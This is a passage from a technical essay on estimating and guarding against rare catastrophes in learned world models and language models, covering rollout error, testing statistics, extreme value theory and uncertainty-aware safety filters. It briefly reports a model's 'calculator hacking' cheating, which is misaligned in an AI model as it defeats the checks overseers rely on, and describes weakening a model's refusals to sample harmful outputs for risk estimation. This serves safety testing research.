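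Such a shield can therefore fail to prevent even harms it has labels for. Seo and colleagues add that a world model's predictions can also be imprecise or biased in situations that its training data covers, particularly when the environment is complex or random.

### Errors that build up

During training, a world model usually predicts the next frames from real ones. In a rollout, it predicts from its own earlier output, so small errors in one prediction make the next one a little worse. The video model in *SafeDojo* has this problem, so *SafeDojo* sometimes freezes the input frames during training to teach the model to tolerate poor input.

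On generated video, the harm predictor gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen step with a collision than to a randomly chosen step without one in 97.0% of comparisons on one group of tasks, and in 91.3% on the group with the longest tasks. The groups differ in other ways, so accumulated error may explain only part of the gap.

How fast errors grow depends on the situation. If a model adds an error of 1 centimetre at each step and earlier errors stay the same size, a rollout of 15 steps ends up to 15 centimetres off. If each step also enlarges the existing error by 20%, as might happen in a skid, the total is

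1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2¹⁴ ≈ 72 centimetres.

This error makes the forecast useless for a robot half a metre from the water. The model might predict a fall that would not happen or miss one that would.

Errors in probability add up as well. If a model's next-state probabilities are off by at most ε in total, its estimate of the probability of any event within H steps can be off by up to H × ε. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield tolerates an error of 0.003 per step. Over 15 steps, that adds up to 0.045, or 45 times the 1-in-1,000 risk of the canal path. To estimate that risk to within half its size, the error per step would have to stay below about 0.00003. Shorter rollouts reduce the error but leave more dangers beyond the horizon.

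### How a planner selects errors

A harm predictor that is right about most plans can still approve an unsafe one. If a planner compares 500 plans, 50 of them unsafe, and the model misses 10% of the unsafe ones, five unsafe plans pass as safe. If all the safe plans pass too, the planner chooses from 455 plans, of which only about 1.1% are unsafe.

A planner that picked one of these at random would choose an unsafe plan about once in 91 decisions. But the actual planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, and dangerous plans often have the highest, as the canal shortcut does. If one of the five missed plans ranks first, the planner will choose it, so a risk recall of 90% can still lead to an unsafe choice every time.

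A better model helps less than one might expect. If the model's misses are independent of one another, the figures for 50 unsafe plans are:

| Share of unsafe plans missed | Average number that pass as safe | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |

Searching through more plans makes this worse. If misses were independent, a model that misses 1% of unsafe plans would let at least one through more than 99% of the time when 500 of 5,000 plans are unsafe. In practice, similar plans tend to share the same error, so misses cluster. This means fewer decisions are affected, but more unsafe plans get through in each affected decision. A planner like SafeDreamer's, which draws each new round of plans around the best of the last, could then fill the next round with similar unsafe plans.

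Choosing the highest-rated plan leads to overestimates even if the model has no tendency towards optimism, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse. For example, if two plans are both worth 10 and a model independently rates each of them 12 or 8 with equal probability, its ratings are right on average. But the planner picks the plan with the higher rating, which is 12 three times out of four, so the chosen plan has an average rating of 11.

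Qu and colleagues prove a general version. Write J(a) for the predicted score of plan a, J\*(a) for its true score, and e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a) for the error. Let â be the plan that the planner chooses and a\* the plan that is really best. Since the planner chooses the highest predicted score, J(â) ≥ J(a\*), which rearranges to

e(â) ≥ [J\*(a\*) − J\*(â)] + e(a\*).

The term in square brackets is what the agent loses by not choosing the best plan, and it is never negative. If the model's error on each fixed plan averages zero, then e(a\*) also averages zero, so on average the model overrates the chosen plan by at least the average loss.

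The same inequality limits the loss to e(â) − e(a\*), the difference between the model's errors on two plans, and doesn't include its errors on the other 498. Average accuracy over a test set is therefore a poor guide to how well a planner will do, because the planner tends to pick the plans that the model overrates most. Qu and colleagues expect these to be mainly plans that the training data don't cover.

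### What more accident data would fix

The driving study suggests that more accident data remedies survivorship bias. Such data would help less with most of the other causes.

| Cause | Would more accident data help? |
|---|---|
| Recorded dangers ended safely | Yes |
| Training averages out small details | Partly. Accidents would count for more in the average, but a pedestrian would still be a small part of each frame |
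| Safe and unsafe scenes share a latent state | Not by itself. The encoder also has to learn to keep what matters for safety |
| The model barely responds to actions | Yes, if the data show different actions in similar situations |
| The model invents safe endings | Only for the kinds of failure that the data contain |
| Errors build up in a rollout | A little, by making each step more accurate near accidents |
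| The planner selects errors | Partly. There would be fewer errors to find, but the planner would still favour those that remained |

Data on rare catastrophes are hard to get. The neutral world model learned from 6,194 crash clips, which were available because many cars have dashcams. Nobody has thousands of videos of an accident such as a parcel robot falling into a canal. Dashcam video also shows only what the driver did, not what would have happened if the driver had braked a second earlier.

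Training data can also contain too few kinds of failure. For a robot that pulls blocks out of a Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues recorded 720 attempts, including 90 failures, but most of the ways the tower can fall did not appear in the data.

Qu and colleagues stage accidents in a simulator to collect data on them. They let half-trained driving policies make mistakes and add random noise to the controls. They also write scripts that override a competent driver for a few steps, braking where it would drive on or accelerating where it would brake. The scripts withhold braking only while the driver could still stop in time. At every step, the researchers record what an expert policy would have done, so the data contain both the consequences of the mistake and a way to correct it.

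Staging can cover only mistakes that these methods produce and the simulator can reproduce. A planner that learns from the result will also start to drive differently, and may reach situations nobody staged. So the researchers keep training the model while the planner drives in the simulator. After every 256 steps, they update it on an equal mix of old data and the planner's recent driving, including any new collisions.

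## How much testing would reveal a rare catastrophe?

More accident data can reduce the number of dangers that a model misses, but a tester still has to find out how many remain. The tester can run the agent many times and count the losses, but even a long test can miss a rare danger. If each trip along the canal shortcut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the robot, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 trips will pass without a loss.

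### Counting clean trials

To claim with 95% confidence that the risk per trip is below p, a tester needs so many clean trips that a risk of p would have caused at least one loss 95% of the time. The number of trips n must satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which for small p means that n is about 3/p.

| Risk per trip | Chance that 1,000 trips contain no loss | Clean trips needed to rule out this risk |
|---|---|---|
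| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 |

If one robot falls in during the test, the tester needs about 4,700 trips instead of 3,000 to make the same claim about a risk of 1 in 1,000. Measuring the risk takes far more trips than showing that it is low. An estimate that usually lands within 20% of the true value requires about 100,000 trips, and about 100 of those would end in the canal.

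*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker that thinks the harm of one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it was worth selling.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and that they come from the same mix of tasks and conditions as real use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that this mix varies between users and over time. Three thousand trips without a catastrophe in a dry summer put an upper bound on the risk of a trip in similar weather, but not on the risk of a trip in icy conditions.

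### How many rollouts are enough?

Rollouts in a simulator cost no robots, so a tester can run far more of them. Goodall and Belardinelli proved two theorems about how many their shield needs. Let ε be the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability of staying safe, and let δ be the acceptable chance of a larger error. If the simulator uses the true transition probabilities, the number of rollouts m must satisfy

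m ≥ (1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ).

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from its true value. For a learned model, the requirement becomes

m ≥ (2 / ε²) × ln(2/δ), provided that D ≤ ε/n in every state.

Here n is the number of steps the check covers. D is the total variation distance between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state, meaning the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of next states. The learned model requires four times as many rollouts because halving the sampling error takes that many.

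The shield in the Atari experiments used 512 rollouts and an ε of 0.09. The formula for a learned model gives only about 75% confidence in each check at those settings, and 95% confidence would take 911 rollouts. An error of 0.09 is 90 times the risk of the canal path. Even in a perfect simulator, 512 rollouts would more often than not include no fall.

A tester with a perfect simulator who only wants to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 can stop after 3,000 rollouts without a catastrophe. Estimating the risk over 30 steps to within 0.001 at the same confidence takes about 1.8 million rollouts with a perfect simulator and about 7.4 million with a learned model. These numbers are much larger because they come from Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every probability, including those near one half, where chance causes much more scatter.

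The condition on the model is harder to meet. With these settings, D must be below about 0.000033 in every state, and even that doesn't guarantee the model includes the catastrophe. Suppose the robot has a 0.000033 chance of sliding into the canal at each of the 30 steps, or about 0.001 in total. A model that always predicts "stays on the path" is wrong by 0.000033 at each step, which meets the condition. All 7.4 million rollouts will end safely, so the estimated risk will be zero. The theorem still holds, since zero is within 0.001 of the true risk, but the estimate is useless.

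A smaller ε would exclude this model. An ε of 0.0001 requires about 740 million rollouts, which a large computer could supply, and a D below 0.0000033, which only real experience can. Goodall and Belardinelli also calculated how much experience is enough for a simple model that counts outcomes. With S possible next states and A actions, the agent must have tried each action it might plausibly take in a state at least

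(S² / D²) × ln(2AS/δ)

times. With four next states, four actions and the looser limit of 0.000033, that is about 93 billion tries. The formula is cautious, and fewer may do. But a tester could measure the risk of the shortcut directly with a tiny fraction of that experience. More computing power buys more rollouts, and no number of rollouts reveals an event to which the model gives no probability.

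### Searching for failures

If a simulator includes the catastrophe, a tester can find it much faster by choosing which cases to run. Uesato and colleagues let the tester choose the starting conditions, such as the shape of a racetrack or a simulated humanoid robot's initial posture. They trained a neural network to predict how likely the agent was to fail from each start.

The finished agents failed too rarely to supply training data for the failure predictor. The humanoid was trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and afterward it fell about once in 110,000. The researchers therefore used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. To find a failure of the finished agent, the tester draws a batch of random starts, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

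The same predictor can also help estimate the overall risk through importance sampling. The tester runs risky cases more often than they really occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose that 1% of the parcel robot's trips cross ice, one icy trip in ten ends in the canal, and all other trips are safe. A thousand random trips in a simulator would contain one fall on average. If the tester makes half of the trips icy, there will be about 50 falls. Icy trips are then 50 times as common as in reality, so each fall counts as 1/50, and the estimate is 50 × (1/50) / 1,000 = 0.001.

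| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one crash in the driving simulator | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
| Find one fall of the humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Estimate the crash risk to within a factor of 3 | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes |
| Estimate the fall risk to within a factor of 3 | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes |

Across five agents, searching for a failure took a median of 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the risk of failure took 14 and 34 times fewer episodes, respectively. Random testing needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall even once, so a tester could use as many episodes for testing as for training and still conclude that it never falls.

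Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search that retested the agent from the starting conditions where it had failed during training. For one of the humanoid agents, this search found no failures. The agent had learned to handle those conditions but could still fall from others. Passing a test made of known accidents can therefore be misleading, especially if the agent trained on them.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. That seems reasonable for a humanoid that loses its balance, but less so for an expert driver, who may crash only at speeds a beginner never reaches. If the predictor gives a dangerous start a low score, the tester will rarely run it and will often underestimate the risk.

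Testers of language models face the same problem. An assistant with 99.999% reliability makes ten errors in a million answers, compared with 1,000 at 99.9%. Confirming the higher figure takes about 300,000 answers without an error. The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a small number of runs to identify which inputs are prone to failure, then samples those inputs more heavily and corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling.

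### Making the agent worse on purpose

A tester can also change the agent instead of its inputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely words, but with 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

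To avoid drawing so many samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. They drew answers from this version and weighted each one by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to get matching results. With 500 samples, it could estimate a harm probability of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

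The estimate is right only if the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can. The researchers ensure this by mixing some of the original's probabilities into those of the unsafe version. They also need access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harm. The judge is another language model, and any harm it overlooks is counted as safe.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of the model, but they measure a trend. They blend its word-by-word predictions with the original model's in different proportions and record how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share grows, so they extend the line to estimate the original's rate. If compliance fell from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over two equal steps, they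 would predict 0.01% after a third.

They tested this on requests that the model Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to identify which requests it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer attempts, and did better than importance sampling. Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line in one pair of models and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

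### Approaching the failure in stages

Some searches start from near misses. The tester runs 100 random cases, keeps the ten worst, and makes small changes to them to generate 100 new cases that are all at least as bad as the mildest of the ten. Each round keeps the worst tenth, so after running only a few hundred cases over three rounds, the tester knows that the remaining cases are the worst 1 in 1,000.

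Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They looked for answers that were far too long and, in the open-weight models, for endless repetition. With as few as 200 runs and no access to the models' internals, they could produce severe cases and estimate their probability.

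The search needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure, as the length of an answer does. If the parcel robot is always either well clear of the edge or in the water, there are no near misses to guide the search. Uesato and colleagues ruled out these methods because they recorded only whether their agents had failed. The probability also applies only to the prompts the tester samples from. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, and advise against reading the results as rates in actual use.

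### Extrapolating from near misses

In a sample of 1,000 episodes, the worst 0.1% is a single episode, so a plain average of the worst 0.1% can change a lot from one sample to the next. Extreme value theory provides a way to estimate the probability of events worse than any on record. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) use it in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* to train agents that keep their average loss in the very worst outcomes low.

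The method picks a high threshold u and looks only at the outcomes X that exceed it. A theorem from the 1970s shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts above a high enough threshold follow a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y) ≈ P(X > u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The program fits σ, which sets the scale, and ξ, which sets how slowly the tail thins out. If ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−y/σ).

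Suppose the edge of the canal is 100 centimetres from the robot's usual line. In 1,000 trips, the robot drifts more than 50 centimetres towards the water 50 times, and on those trips it passes the 50-centimetre mark by an average of 10 centimetres. If ξ is 0, the chance of reaching the edge is 0.05 × e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 3,000 per trip. If ξ is 0.2 and the average is the same, the chance is about 1 in 1,150. Fifty drifts are too few to distinguish reliably between these two values of ξ.

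A lower threshold supplies more data but includes ordinary outcomes, which the curve may not fit, while a higher one leaves too few points to fit. Davar and colleagues choose the threshold with a series of statistical tests and use the plain average when no threshold gives a good fit. In simulations, their agents did better than agents that relied on the plain average.

The estimate assumes that the catastrophe belongs to the same smooth tail of the distribution as the near misses. That may be true when a robot drifts a little further than usual. But a fall on ice has a different cause, so measuring drifts on dry stone doesn't help estimate how likely it is.

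*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds the same curve into a critic that predicts the whole range of possible returns, not just their average. The method fits the tail to the critic's own predictions, which stabilizes estimates that would otherwise depend on a few rare samples. But a critic trained without any examples of catastrophe has no basis for predicting one, and the fitted tail would leave it out too.

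### Learning from a handful of failures

After a catastrophe has happened once, engineers can study the record, but the record may cover only seconds. A neural network trained on so little data tends to memorise its accidental details. *Rare Event Modeling with Self-Regularized Normalizing Flows* (Dawson, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CALNF, a method that learns from a few failures together with a larger number of normal records.

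CALNF is a method for inferring the hidden conditions behind a failure, such as how a damaged aircraft responds to its controls. It draws several random subsets of the failure data, gives each subset and the normal data its own label, and trains one network on all of them. The network therefore has to use a shared description of normal and failed operation. CALNF then searches for the combination of labels that best fits all the failure data.

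In one test, the network learned from ten normal flights of a drone and one flight on which a control surface had failed. It modelled a second failed flight better than existing methods. The researchers also studied the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022, when the airline cancelled more than 16,000 flights. From the flight times on the first four days, CALNF inferred that Las Vegas, Phoenix and Dallas were running short of aircraft. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half of the aircraft bound for them passed through Denver or Chicago, where the weather was severe.

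An engineer can use such a model to generate new disruptions like the old one and test a system against them. Dawson and colleagues state that the method does not estimate how likely a failure is. They also assume that failures share some structure with normal operation, so the method may not help with a failure that looks radically different. It also needs at least one failure to learn from, so a parcel robot would have to fall into the canal at least once before engineers could apply the method to that kind of accident.

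### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A developer may test a language model on 1,000 requests and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the worst case in a large set of requests from a much smaller one. For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If one request in n has a score of at least ψ, extreme value theory suggests that for the highest scores

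ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a larger n.

One study used 900 requests to predict the risk that an AI model would give instructions for making dangerous substances across 90,000 requests. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the study's test sizes, forecasts for the single riskiest request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make an AI model look safer than it is.

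The line may not stay straight beyond the data, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to sets about 1,000 times larger than the test. They also assume that future requests will resemble the test requests, but people who want to misuse a model change their wording until something works. Wording can matter a great deal. When Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about 1 in 8 million. For one of 25 innocent rewrites of the same question, the estimate was 28%.

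OpenAI tests its models on real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an older model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write a replacement. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. They set the detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or 1 answer in 33,000, so anything much rarer could reach users unnoticed.

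The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The main cause was that the simulated environment did not match the real one closely enough, for example in how software tools responded. If it had, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though the conversations came from users of an older model.

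## Can an agent tell when its predictions should not be trusted?

Testing can't cover every situation, so an agent also needs a way to notice, while it is running, that its model has little basis for a prediction. Engineers usually train several models, called an *ensemble*, on the same data from different random starting values, and check whether their predictions disagree. The models give the same answer where data are plentiful, but their predictions differ where the data don't determine the answer.

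### Separating ignorance from chance

Disagreement measures *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge and, unlike randomness in the world, would shrink with more data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the parcel robot can cross either gravel or frost. It has crossed the gravel hundreds of times, with loose stones pushing it around at random, but it has never driven on frost. Three models each predict how far from the water it will end up, giving an average and a typical spread (the standard deviation).

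| | Gravel | Frost |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 49 ± 20 cm | 30 ± 10 cm |
| Model 2 | 50 ± 20 cm | 50 ± 10 cm |
| Model 3 | 51 ± 20 cm | 70 ± 10 cm |
| Chance (average of the squared spreads) | 400 | 100 |
| Disagreement (variance of the three averages) | 0.7 | 267 |
| Total variance | 401 | 367 |

A shield that used total uncertainty would rate the gravel as more uncertain and prefer the frost, while one that used disagreement between the models would prefer the gravel. The gravel's randomness still matters, but it should be counted in the estimate of risk. If outcomes follow a bell curve, all three models give a risk of roughly 0.6% of ending up in the water on gravel. On frost, every model gives a lower risk, at most about 0.13%, but the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about a billion, so there is little reason to believe any of them.

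An early design was cautious about both kinds of uncertainty. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), Zhang, Cheung and colleagues trained an ensemble of models in varied practice environments, such as carts balancing poles of different lengths, and then moved the agent to an unfamiliar one. There, one version of the agent scored each plan by the average of the worst half of its predicted outcomes. As the agent gathered data, the range of its predictions narrowed and it became less cautious. Across four tasks, the method had fewer catastrophic failures and higher rewards than the comparison methods. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses several models but is stricter, requiring the safety constraints to hold in all of them at once.

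### How close must the agent come to failure?

A warning is of little use unless the agent can still act on it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a latent safety filter, a shield that uses a world model to compute how close the agent will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can.

A classifier gives each latent state a margin, which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The filter scores a course of action by its lowest margin, since one failure makes the whole course unsafe. Say the robot can brake at the canal bend, with margins of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 over the next three steps, or swerve, with margins of 0.6, −0.1 and 0.8. The lowest margin is 0.2 for braking and −0.1 for swerving. The value of the robot's current state is the higher of the two, 0.2.

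Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the backup policy takes over. The filter learns these values by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

An escape that the world model invents, like that of the "teleporting" car, can therefore make a doomed state look safe.

### Treating ignorance as failure

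Seo and colleagues designed UNISafe to remove these false escapes. They train an ensemble to predict the next latent state, and count a step as a failure if the ensemble's disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε. The margin becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ℓ(z) is the classifier's margin for the latent state z, and κ is a positive constant. If the models disagree about frost by more than ε, the second term is negative, and the path counts as a failure even if the predicted ending looks safe. The rest of the calculation stays the same. The filter therefore also avoids states from which the robot could not help entering unfamiliar territory.

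UNISafe separates ignorance from chance with a subtraction like the one in the table, but it uses entropy, another measure of spread, instead of variance. It applies this measure to the latent state and the action together, because a world model can predict a familiar-looking result for an unfamiliar action.

The researchers tested this choice on a simulated car whose 1,000 training runs never entered the forbidden region. A filter that measured unfamiliarity from the latent state alone identified 56% of the unsafe states. Including the action raised this to 87%. UNISafe's measure identified 95%, but it also classified 7% of safe states as unsafe.

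### Setting the threshold

If the uncertainty threshold is too low, the robot stops unnecessarily, while a threshold that is too high lets it continue when its predictions are unreliable. UNISafe sets the threshold using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that doesn't assume the data follow a particular distribution.

Suppose engineers hold back 99 ordinary trips from training and compute an uncertainty score for each. If the next trip takes place under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it exceeds the 95th-smallest of the old scores is therefore at most 5 in 100. If the engineers use that score as the threshold, at most 5% of ordinary trips will raise a false alarm. In general, with n trips and a permitted false alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

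k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

For a rate of 5%, the engineers need at least 19 trips.

The argument requires that the order of the examples doesn't matter. Single steps don't meet this condition because each one depends on the steps before it, so Seo and colleagues use whole runs as the examples. They score each run by a high percentile of its step-by-step uncertainties, which stops a few noisy steps from dominating the score.

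In the car test, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and rated 93% of safe states as safe at the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 raised that share only to 96% and cut the share of safe states rated as safe to 85%.

The guarantee limits how often an ordinary run triggers an alarm, but not how often the detector misses an unfamiliar danger, because the engineers have no examples of unfamiliar dangers to calibrate on. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate could still miss every patch of frost. Seo and colleagues also point out that the guarantee applies only to the detector, not to the whole filter, which also depends on approximate learning.

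### The price of caution

Their larger test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recorded attempts, both safe and unsafe. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
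| Plain latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The cruder measure does not separate ignorance from randomness, so the filter using it also intervened when the outcome was random. It overrode the task policy about 51% of the time, compared with 38% for standard UNISafe and 7% for the plain filter. Its failure rate was two percentage points lower than UNISafe's, but that gap could be due to chance. If the true gap is two points, this filter would be a better choice than UNISafe only if a toppled stack were more than ten times as bad as an unfinished task.

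On a physical arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse. UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with the plain filter, but one attempt in five still failed. That rate would be too high for the canal, though it might be tolerable for wooden blocks.

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) adjust a safety critic's caution according to its uncertainty and improve the critic where data are scarce. They report about 40% fewer violations, with equal or higher rewards.

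### When the models agree and are wrong

An ensemble compares its models' predictions only with each other, so it can miss an error they all make. For example, three models might predict that the robot will stop 49, 50 and 51 centimetres from the water, and it could still fall in. Models that share training data, design and inputs can easily make the same error.

In *When World Models Lie*, a simulated car drove through a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. The ensemble's predictions agreed at least as closely inside the zone as outside, and UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The car also crashed with another filter, ACoFi, which becomes more cautious when its critic's estimates are inconsistent with one another. The critic had learned from the same wrong model, so its estimates remained consistent with that model.

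Long rollouts can also hide errors. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of world model that SafeDreamer and UNISafe use. They trained it five times on each of four simulated tasks, with an ensemble of five predictors. They then ran 50-step rollouts and replayed the same actions in the simulator to see where the robot's body would have been.

When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's members disagreed strongly at first. Within a few steps, their disagreement fell to the level of rollouts that began in familiar states, while the error in the predicted body position remained high. The world model had drifted back to the kinds of states it was trained on. By contrast, a model that worked directly with a robot's joint positions and speeds became unstable in an unfamiliar situation, and its uncertainty rose along with its error.

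The rollouts also overestimated reward, probably because most of the familiar states came from successful behaviour. This could lead a planner to prefer the rollouts that had gone wrong.

UNISafe is partly protected because it keeps track of the lowest margin along a path, so one step above the threshold is enough to reject the path. This does not help if the error builds up over steps that each look familiar. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these world models represent the world, in which case better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix it.

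### Adjusting to observed errors

An agent can also check its predictions against what happens next. The filter in *When World Models Lie* measures prediction error as the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one it infers from the new camera image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction, then searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value. It uses that value to decide whether to intervene. When predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes.

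The filter adjusts the radius through a number αₜ, the share of errors it currently allows to fall outside:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − mₜ).

Here α is the long-run target for the share of errors that fall outside the radius, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and mₜ is 1 if the latest error fell outside and 0 otherwise. The experiments use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each hit raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one error in five falls outside. An upper limit on the radius, set by conformal prediction on recorded runs, keeps the search near realistic states.

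In the slippery zone, the prediction error jumped as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away in time. The researchers also made 480 runs with a physical robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally missed the bin, and counted how many misses each filter prevented. When the camera images arrived ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the best existing filter prevented half as many misses as the new one. UNISafe also did well when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, because it recognised the movement as unfamiliar.

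In a simulated task where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, the researchers deliberately mismatched the world model and the observations. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it rated so many states as unfamiliar. The new filter finished more tasks and still failed much less often than the existing filters other than UNISafe.

The filter's guarantee is loose. With the settings for the physical arm, the share of errors that fall outside the radius is, with 75% confidence, at most 0.45 plus 17 divided by the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, that limit is 62%. The guarantee also covers only prediction errors, not accidents.

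A filter of this kind can react only after a large prediction error. If the parcel robot first touches ice a metre from the edge, that error may come too late. And if the latent state omits the danger, as it omitted the block in the maze experiment, the predicted and inferred states may match until the collision.

### Expanding the trusted region

A filter that avoids everything unfamiliar could permanently prevent an agent from learning about new situations. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that gradually expands the region the agent can explore. It trains an ensemble of seven dynamics models on some initial data, then trains a filter inside those models to avoid both failures and regions where the models disagree strongly. The agent practises in the real environment under this filter. The new data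 make the models more certain near the edge of the trusted region, so the next filter lets the agent explore slightly further.

The researchers tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track, and Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run. In the second, a two-legged robot had to walk. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the comparison methods. It earned more reward than the other safe methods on the cart and about as much as the best of them on the walker, but less than a method with no safety mechanism.

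They also checked the ensemble's trusted region by comparing the predictions of five successive models on the cart task with the simulator over a grid of states. Every state and action they tested inside the region had a prediction error below 0.01. Many outside it did too, so the region was smaller than it needed to be. Unlike the world models in *Biased Dreams*, these models receive the robot's positions and speeds directly.

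The count of failures excludes the initial data, which the researchers collected without safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 steps of initial data. The walker needed 4 million, because its models have to be accurate for many combinations of its six joint commands. The walker's trusted region also grew less than the cart's, and its reward stopped improving. For a robot that can't be replaced, the initial data would have to come from a simulator or from past operation.

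*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar limit on uncertainty to a filter that plans ahead. It reports much safer exploration than with earlier neural-network filters of that type, and about the same performance as standard model-based learning.

### Asking for help

If an uncertain agent can hand the decision to someone else, it can avoid both taking a risk and failing to act. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyses an idealised agent that does this. The agent keeps a list of possible world models, each with a probability based on the evidence so far. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to more than a chosen number β, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

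Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and only the third predicts that the robot will slide on frost into the canal. With β at 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and drives over the frost, but raising β to 0.95 adds the third, so the agent avoids the frost.

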